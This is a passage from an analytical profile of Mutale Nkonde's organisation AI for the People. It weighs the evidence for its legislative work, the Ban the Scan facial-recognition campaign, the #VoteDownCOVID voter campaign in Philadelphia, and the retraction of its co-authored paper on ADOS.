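Congress has not passed either bill. Clarke reintroduced the housing bill in 2021, and she and her Senate allies reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The earlier versions lapsed when their Congresses ended, and the 2025 version will too unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

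Impact assessments came closest to becoming law through a different bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the bill's wording on impact assessments, in section 207(c), came from the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Nkonde also said on the podcast Black Euphoria (2022) that privacy legislation had adopted "pieces of it". A House committee approved the privacy bill by a large majority, but the full House never voted on it. The overlap does not prove that the wording came from Nkonde's team. European data protection law already required impact assessments for risky uses of personal data, and Nkonde has acknowledged that Europe was working on the same problem.

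Nkonde responds to this record by saying that the bills were never likely to pass. She told With a Side of Knowledge that they "really sought to start a conversation", because her side did not control both houses and the presidency. By that standard, she called the Algorithmic Accountability Act "incredibly successful". Newspapers ran editorials on algorithmic accountability, and her team was happy even with opinion pieces attacking the bill, because people were talking about it.

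This defence is partly fair, because members of Congress often introduce bills to draw attention to a problem, and a later Congress sometimes picks them up. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of federal AI policy, found that advocates of AI ethics had "remarkable success" in getting attention for social and ethical questions but only partial success in changing the policy agenda. But if even hostile coverage counts as success, it is hard to see what would count as failure. Nkonde's team also sought co-sponsors, so she wanted more than a conversation. She told With a Side of Knowledge that they struggled to win them because they first had to explain the science, while scandals and the threat of war took up everyone's attention.

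### Ban the Scan in New York

AI for the People's clearest attempt to change the law through film was Ban the Scan, a campaign Amnesty International launched in early 2021. It sought a total ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance by police and other government agencies, according to Amnesty International's *Call to Ban Facial Recognition Technology that amplifies racist policing*. The campaign began in New York, where residents could use its website to submit comments on the police's use of the technology and, later, to request official records.

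The campaign's own central story was about Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser. In August 2020 dozens of New York police officers tried to force their way into his apartment, accusing him of assaulting an officer by shouting into a megaphone. A camera caught one officer holding a facial recognition report that matched Ingram to an Instagram photo. The police left after he livestreamed the siege and a crowd gathered.

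AI for the People co-produced a film for the campaign, according to the Council on Foundations, and Nkonde spoke for the campaign in public. But Amnesty International's *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing* lists eight New York partners, including the New York Civil Liberties Union, a state senator and the city's public advocate. Volunteers did much of the research, mapping more than 25,500 cameras across the city. In a report on Good Morning America's website, a deputy police commissioner told ABC News that victims of violent crime were "overwhelmingly" people of colour, and that they wanted the police to catch those responsible. Anyone trying to persuade Black New Yorkers to support a ban would need to answer this argument.

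New York still had no such ban in November 2025. Amnesty International was still calling for one in *USA* (2025), and said that two city council bills restricting facial recognition had majority sponsorship but had not passed. More than 2,700 police documents obtained by Amnesty showed that the department spent over $5 million on facial recognition in 2019 and 2020, and that it stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015 after finding too many errors. Amnesty got the documents through a records request it filed before the campaign began and a five-year lawsuit.

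If the council passes a ban, AI for the People will be able to say that it contributed, meaning that its work plausibly helped. To attribute the ban to the organisation, someone would have to show that it would have come later, or not at all, without the film.

The usual way to test whether the film had an effect is to use a control group. *Experiments in Advocacy* (50CAN, 2023) recommends this to campaigners. AI for the People could have shown the film in randomly chosen council districts, then compared how many residents contacted their council members in those districts and in the others.

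Without a comparison like that, it is hard to separate the film's effect from other influences. Boston, Portland and San Francisco had banned police use of facial recognition before Ban the Scan began. Another documentary, *Coded Bias*, dealt with much the same subject, and its director, Shalini Kantayya, also promoted Ban the Scan, according to Firelight Media's *Shalini Kantayya on Coded Bias and Data Rights as Human Rights*.

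### Pressure on companies

Nkonde told Untying Knots that industry had never been her focus, because she did not believe capitalism rewards racial justice. But she thought companies respond to markets, so grassroots action could change what customers expect while policy changed the conditions companies work under.

In June 2020, Amazon decided to stop selling facial recognition to police for a year. The decision, which Coded Bias' *Activist Toolkit* mentions, partly fits this idea. Amazon acted during the George Floyd protests, after years of criticism from researchers and civil rights groups. No federal law required the pause, although Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the year to write rules. Public pressure and the prospect of a law may have been enough to get one company to pause temporarily, but nothing links the decision to AI for the People.

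The organisation's best candidate for a change it influenced is the labelling of manipulated media, which Clarke's 2019 deepfakes bill would have required. In May 2020 Nkonde told With a Side of Knowledge that Facebook and YouTube were taking up such proposals, and called this a case where "we've been able to push industry with the threat of regulation". But the platforms had other reasons to act, including an approaching election and the uproar over a slowed-down video that made Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. By the end of the year Nkonde was more careful, telling Untying Knots that Twitter had labelled content during the election but "I don't think that can be attributed to us".

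## The 2020 voter campaign and the retracted study

Nkonde was less cautious about #VoteDownCOVID, a campaign AI for the People ran in Philadelphia before the November 2020 presidential election. It was the organisation's first project and remains its best documented. It also led to a research paper, which the journal retracted eleven months after publication.

### The message and the counter-message

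The campaign opposed American Descendants of Slavery (ADOS), a movement seeking reparations for Black Americans descended from people enslaved in the United States. Yvette Carnell, a former Democratic staffer, and Antonio Moore, a lawyer, founded ADOS in 2016. In 2020 ADOS urged its supporters to "vote down ballot", meaning to vote for Democrats in lower races, such as those for Congress, but leave the presidential race blank unless Joe Biden promised a reparations plan with a budget.

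Carnell explained the idea on CNN on 16 August, shortly before the Democratic convention. In *Disinformation creep*, which was later retracted, Nkonde, Rodriguez, Cortana and colleagues (2021) quote her as saying "we haven't encouraged anyone to stay home", but they still consider the message a threat to Black turnout. Blank votes can matter in a close race. Nkonde and colleagues point out that in Michigan in 2016, more than 75,000 ballots had no vote for president, and Trump won the state by about 10,000 votes.

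Nkonde told Untying Knots that her team looked for disinformation from inside the United States because everyone else was watching Russia. They found five campaigns aimed at Black voters and had the money to oppose one. They first asked the social media platforms to take it down, without success. Nkonde believed the platforms didn't understand race. She said they assumed all Black people were Democrats, so they couldn't see how one Black person might discourage another from voting.

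The platforms may also have had a better reason to leave up posts like the tweet that Nkonde and colleagues reproduce. The tweet describes how to withhold a vote until a candidate makes a promise, which is ordinary political bargaining, and removing it would have meant censoring a political demand.

AI for the People then tried counter-messaging, which means publishing a rival message to weaken one judged harmful. It worked with MoveOn, a progressive advocacy group that was supporting Biden. They recruited media makers and activists in Philadelphia with large followings, and collected stories from Black residents about how COVID had affected them. MoveOn helped turn the material into five videos, which presented voting as a way for Black people to use their power and save their lives. Questlove, the drummer of the Philadelphia band the Roots, promoted the campaign on social media.

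None of the videos repeated the phrase "vote down ballot". Nkonde calls this strategic silence, declining to repeat a harmful message to avoid spreading it. It makes the most sense when few people have heard the message, but by then CNN had broadcast this one nationally. Silence also left ADOS's argument unanswered, since a video on COVID didn't tell people who cared about reparations what Biden would do about them.

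### What 8.4 million impressions could mean

Nkonde measured the campaign with a tool called Signal. Between 26 October and 3 November, #VoteDownCOVID got 8.4 million impressions on Facebook and Twitter, compared with 2.3 million for "vote down ballot". An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so showing a post to the same person five times counts as five impressions.

The total does not measure how many Black Philadelphians saw the campaign, let alone how many voted because of it. In the hypothetical calculation below, every figure except the 8.4 million is made up.

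| Hypothetical figures | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 8.4 million | 8.4 million |
| Times each person saw a post | 4 | 40 |
| People reached | 2.1 million | 210,000 |
| Share who were Black Philadelphians | 1% | 50% |
| Black Philadelphians reached | 21,000 | 105,000 |
| Share of them who voted only because of the campaign | 1% | 0% |
| Extra voters | 210 | 0 |

In Case B the campaign reaches five times as many of the people it was meant for but changes nothing. Case A may be closer to what happened with Questlove's posts, because a celebrity's followers live all over the country.

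The comparison with the rival message is not much more informative. The same person could have seen both, and seeing one more often does not cancel the effect of the other. ADOS had also been spreading its message since at least August, while Nkonde's figures cover only the last nine days. About half of Philadelphia's ballots came by mail, so some voters there had probably voted before that period began.

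Nkonde drew a wider lesson from the numbers, telling Untying Knots that culture and celebrity were a good way of "capturing policy makers", and that those she had been lecturing about content moderation finally understood it "because we had Questlove". This would be valuable evidence for the organisation's whole approach, but impression counts cannot support it because they do not show whether any lawmakers watched.

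### Did the campaign defeat the boycott?

Nkonde has since made a much stronger claim, that Black-led groups around Philadelphia used the research to defeat ADOS's calls to boycott the election. In the paper, Nkonde and colleagues were more careful and left the outcomes of the counter-messaging to "future work".

Some of the election results seem to support the claim. Philadelphians cast 749,317 ballots, a turnout of 66.35% of registered voters, according to the Philadelphia County Board of Elections' *2020 General Election Results* (2020). NBC Philadelphia called it the city's highest turnout since 1984.

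Turnout is an indirect test, though, because someone who voted only "down ballot" still counts toward it. The number of blank presidential votes is a better test. NBC Philadelphia reports 604,175 votes for Biden and 132,870 for Trump, which leaves about 12,300 ballots, or 1.6%, without a vote for either. Some of those went to the Libertarian candidate or to write-ins, so the share left blank was smaller. If ADOS's call had caught on widely in a city with so many Black voters, that share would probably have been higher.

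The boycott of the presidential race seems to have failed in Philadelphia. But it may never have had much support there, and nobody has shown that it was gaining ground before the videos appeared.

The results in Black neighbourhoods show no sign of a surge either. While votes were still being counted, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly was supposed to turn out huge for Biden. It didn't* (2020) compared Biden's margins with Hillary Clinton's in 2016. Biden's were smaller in 23 of the city's 30 majority-Black wards, though the newspaper expected that a handful of those gaps might close. WHYY's *Mapping Philly's most surprising election takeaways* also found that Democratic gains were rare in the city and mostly came in places such as Center City and Manayunk.

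Turnout in 2016 was also easy to beat. BuzzFeed News' *Turnout Was Down In Some Of Philadelphia's Most Reliably Democratic Areas* found that turnout fell by more than 10% from 2012 to 2016 in 12 Philadelphia wards, all majority Black.

The campaign's claim to have changed the election needs evidence, and the ward results provide none. They don't prove that the campaign failed, though. Margins depend on Trump's votes as well as Biden's, and the pandemic limited canvassing and left many families coping with illness or lost income. Biden might have done worse without the videos.

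Black voters also saw appeals other than #VoteDownCOVID. In a list of its achievements, MoveOn (2020) reported 50 million video ad impressions among young voters of colour in 17 battleground states, about six times the total for the Philadelphia campaign. MoveOn also said it had tested more than 20 videos and found statistically significant effects on voters. It therefore knew how to run the kind of test that could have supported Nkonde's claim, but it did not say in the list whether it had tested the five Philadelphia videos.

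Any lasting effect is also hard to see. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's campaign to win over Black Philadelphians had some success* (2024) counted about 22,600 people who "sat out" the 2024 presidential election, apparently meaning that about that many fewer people voted than in 2020. About 80% of them lived in majority-Black precincts.

### A much larger test of online advertising

The best evidence on how online political messages affected turnout in 2020 comes from a far bigger campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on advertisements against Trump and for Biden in five states, including Pennsylvania. It randomly selected some voters who would not be shown the advertisements. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, used official voting records to compare turnout in the two groups.

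People whom Facebook could match to the target list saw an average of 754 advertisements each. The programme changed turnout by −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. It had no significant effect among the roughly 234,000 Black voters in the study. The most encouraging result for a Democratic campaign was among people who leaned towards Biden, whose turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points, or four extra voters per thousand.

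If all 8.4 million of #VoteDownCOVID's impressions had gone to registered voters in Philadelphia, each voter would have seen about seven, roughly a hundredth of the exposure per voter in Acronym's programme.

The two campaigns differed in ways that might favour Nkonde's. Acronym wanted to change opinions of Trump rather than raise turnout, and it aimed at voters with middling views of him. The study also left out everyone over 55. A neighbour's story about surviving COVID, shared by someone the viewer already follows, could work better than a sponsored news article. But it would have to work far better to defeat a boycott in nine days. Aggarwal and colleagues doubt that digital advertising moves turnout by more than about a percentage point, even in more typical elections.

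### What the paper claimed about ADOS

Nkonde and nine co-authors published *Disinformation creep* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review on 18 January 2021. The paper was meant to explain the threat the campaign had been fighting.

They collected 534,000 tweets from November 2019 to September 2020 that contained "ADOS" or one of two related terms. MoveOn also arranged access to the Twitter "firehose", a feed of all public tweets, which supplied another 1.36 million. They used the larger set only to count tweets per day and compare the peaks with events in the news.

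Nkonde and colleagues used "disinformation creep" to mean taking a legitimate grievance, adding slight distortions and reinterpreting breaking news, until people adopt a view that works against their own interests. When Biden chose Kamala Harris as his running mate, for example, Carnell tweeted criticism of Harris's record as a prosecutor and stressed that she was not descended from people enslaved in the United States. Nkonde and colleagues saw this as using real anger about criminal justice to turn Black voters against the Democrats.

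The definition is very loose. Disinformation normally means a falsehood someone spreads on purpose, but much of what the paper describes is opinion. People can disagree with Carnell about immigration, or about who represents Black Americans, without either side lying. The definition also requires the researchers to know what Black voters' real interests are, and they assumed those interests lay in voting for Biden.

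To show that ADOS was insincere, the paper claimed that the ADOS network had shown a "lack of concern" about COVID, which was killing Black Americans at a disproportionate rate, and that the death of Chadwick Boseman, the star of *Black Panther*, had "barely registered" in the network's conversation. Other researchers could check both claims because they were about how often people tweeted about a subject.

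The paper also called it "natural to suspect" that Russia was propping up ADOS, but set the question aside. The team had used software to estimate how many of the accounts were bots, but did not report the result.

### The reviews and the retraction

ADOS complained, and the journal commissioned a review from a Harvard researcher outside its staff, then asked for a second opinion from Bruce Desmarais, a political scientist at Penn State. Desmarais (2021), in *Post-publication review*, identified a basic problem with the data. Tweets collected because they contain "ADOS" show only what people say when they use that word. A member who tweeted about a relative with COVID, or mourned Boseman, would usually have no reason to add the hashtag.

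Desmarais therefore used two samples. For the first, he re-downloaded the paper's original tweets using their ID numbers and recovered 246,793, a little under half. For the second, he randomly picked 500 accounts from that set, giving more weight to those that tweeted more, and collected everything they posted over the period. He then drew tweets from these timelines to match the first sample's daily counts. The second sample gives a better picture of what active ADOS supporters talked about.

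He searched both for a list of COVID-related terms, which appeared in 3.2% of the recovered tweets and 4.6% of the timeline tweets. For comparison, another researcher found that about 11% of tweets by 20 Senate candidates were about COVID in the last month of the 2020 campaign. Desmarais thought that the ADOS figures were not especially high, but that they did not justify the phrase "lack of concern". The figures are also minimums, since a tweet can be about the pandemic without using any of the listed terms, and both samples include months before it reached the United States.

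The paper had looked at the wrong day for reaction to Boseman's death. His family announced it on Twitter at 10 pm Eastern time on 28 August 2020, so most of the reaction came on the 29th. That day, obvious keywords about Boseman appeared in about 4% of the recovered tweets and about 5% of those from the timelines, a large share for one person's death.

The numbers are limited because half the original tweets had disappeared, perhaps not at random, and because a tweet that mentions COVID may still show little concern for its victims. In one March 2020 tweet, Carnell used a story about the virus to argue for tighter borders. Desmarais refuted the claim of silence, but he did not examine what the tweets said about the pandemic.

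He also found that the paper showed no results from much of the analysis it describes, including the machine learning, and that the team had not shared the code. The conclusions rested mainly on a few tweets by ADOS's leaders. Nkonde and colleagues said they "chose the ones that best illustrated the point we wanted to make". Desmarais declined to judge their reading of the tweets, which he said was outside his expertise. He would have advised them to drop the statistics and write only about the tweets.

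The journal retracted the paper on 20 December 2021, although both reviews were complete in August. According to the HKS Misinformation Review's *Retraction note* (2021), some of the main conclusions could not "be considered reliable or valid", and the authors had conceded several of the defects. The editors admitted "a failure of the journal's editorial process" and promised to examine their procedures.

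### What ADOS and Nkonde said

ADOS had published a rebuttal in June 2021. Leo Carney, a co-founder of ADOS of Mississippi, quoted it in an opinion essay for the Mississippi Free Press. The rebuttal rejected "in the strongest terms possible" the charge that ADOS had manipulated Black people into voting Republican or not voting at all, and it called the paper part of a smear campaign. Carnell also complained, in a statement that EURweb reprinted, that the authors had blocked ADOS on social media and ignored its calls and emails.

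The objection about MoveOn is hard to dismiss. MoveOn employed five of the ten authors when the paper came out, according to The Harvard Crimson. It had also given money to Nkonde and two of the others for the Philadelphia campaign. The paper disclosed all this, but the people who judged ADOS to be spreading disinformation were also running a campaign against it, alongside a group that wanted Biden to win. Their work needed an independent check before publication, and the journal's peer review was not good enough.

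Carnell and Moore sued Harvard, MoveOn and the individual authors for defamation in 2022. The case ended in a settlement in May 2023, according to an editor's note in The College Fix's *Harvard 'misinformation' journal sued for defamation, false statements*. A settlement does not establish whether the paper was defamatory.

A few days before the retraction, Nkonde asked the journal to reconsider. She said that it had given in to a coordinated, racist campaign led by ADOS supporters, and that retraction would endanger the careers of Black women scholars. She also complained that the team had answered the journal's questions in September and then heard nothing until December, when the journal announced its decision without letting them correct the paper.

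The journal's account does not contradict this, since it mentions inviting the authors to respond but not offering them a correction. Desmarais's advice suggests they could have salvaged a shorter essay about the leaders' tweets, but it would have been a different paper, without the evidence about what the wider network did or ignored.

Nkonde's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute attributes the retraction to an online harassment campaign by "a far right group" and does not mention the reviews or the errors. Harassment may well have happened, and it would be serious, but it would not change how many tweets mentioned COVID.

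The profile does not name the group, but it is evidently ADOS. The profile's label for the group is disputed. Nkonde and colleagues had called ADOS "nativist and populist" because of its stance on immigration. But ADOS also campaigns for reparations and told its supporters to vote for Democrats in every race but one. Carney describes its advocacy foundation as bipartisan.

### The cost in trust

AI for the People asks Black audiences to trust its claims about systems they cannot inspect. Here it told them that a Black political movement was deceiving them, and the central evidence did not hold up when somebody checked it. People who already shared ADOS's frustration with the Democrats now had a reason to distrust AI for the People on facial recognition too. Sceptics in Congress, who had once suspected that Nkonde's complaints about technology were just a grudge, could cite the retraction.

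Despite the damage, people working in AI ethics and policy supported Nkonde, according to her Oxford profile, and recorded grants to AI for the People rose in both 2022 and 2023.

But the retraction did lose her part of the audience she most wanted. In 2023 theGrio, a news outlet for Black Americans, published a video interview with her about racial bias in technology. The editors later took it down and explained in a note on its page, *Mutale Nkonde on combatting racial bias in technology*, that the video had not addressed the controversy over the retracted paper. They did not say that anything in it about technology was wrong.
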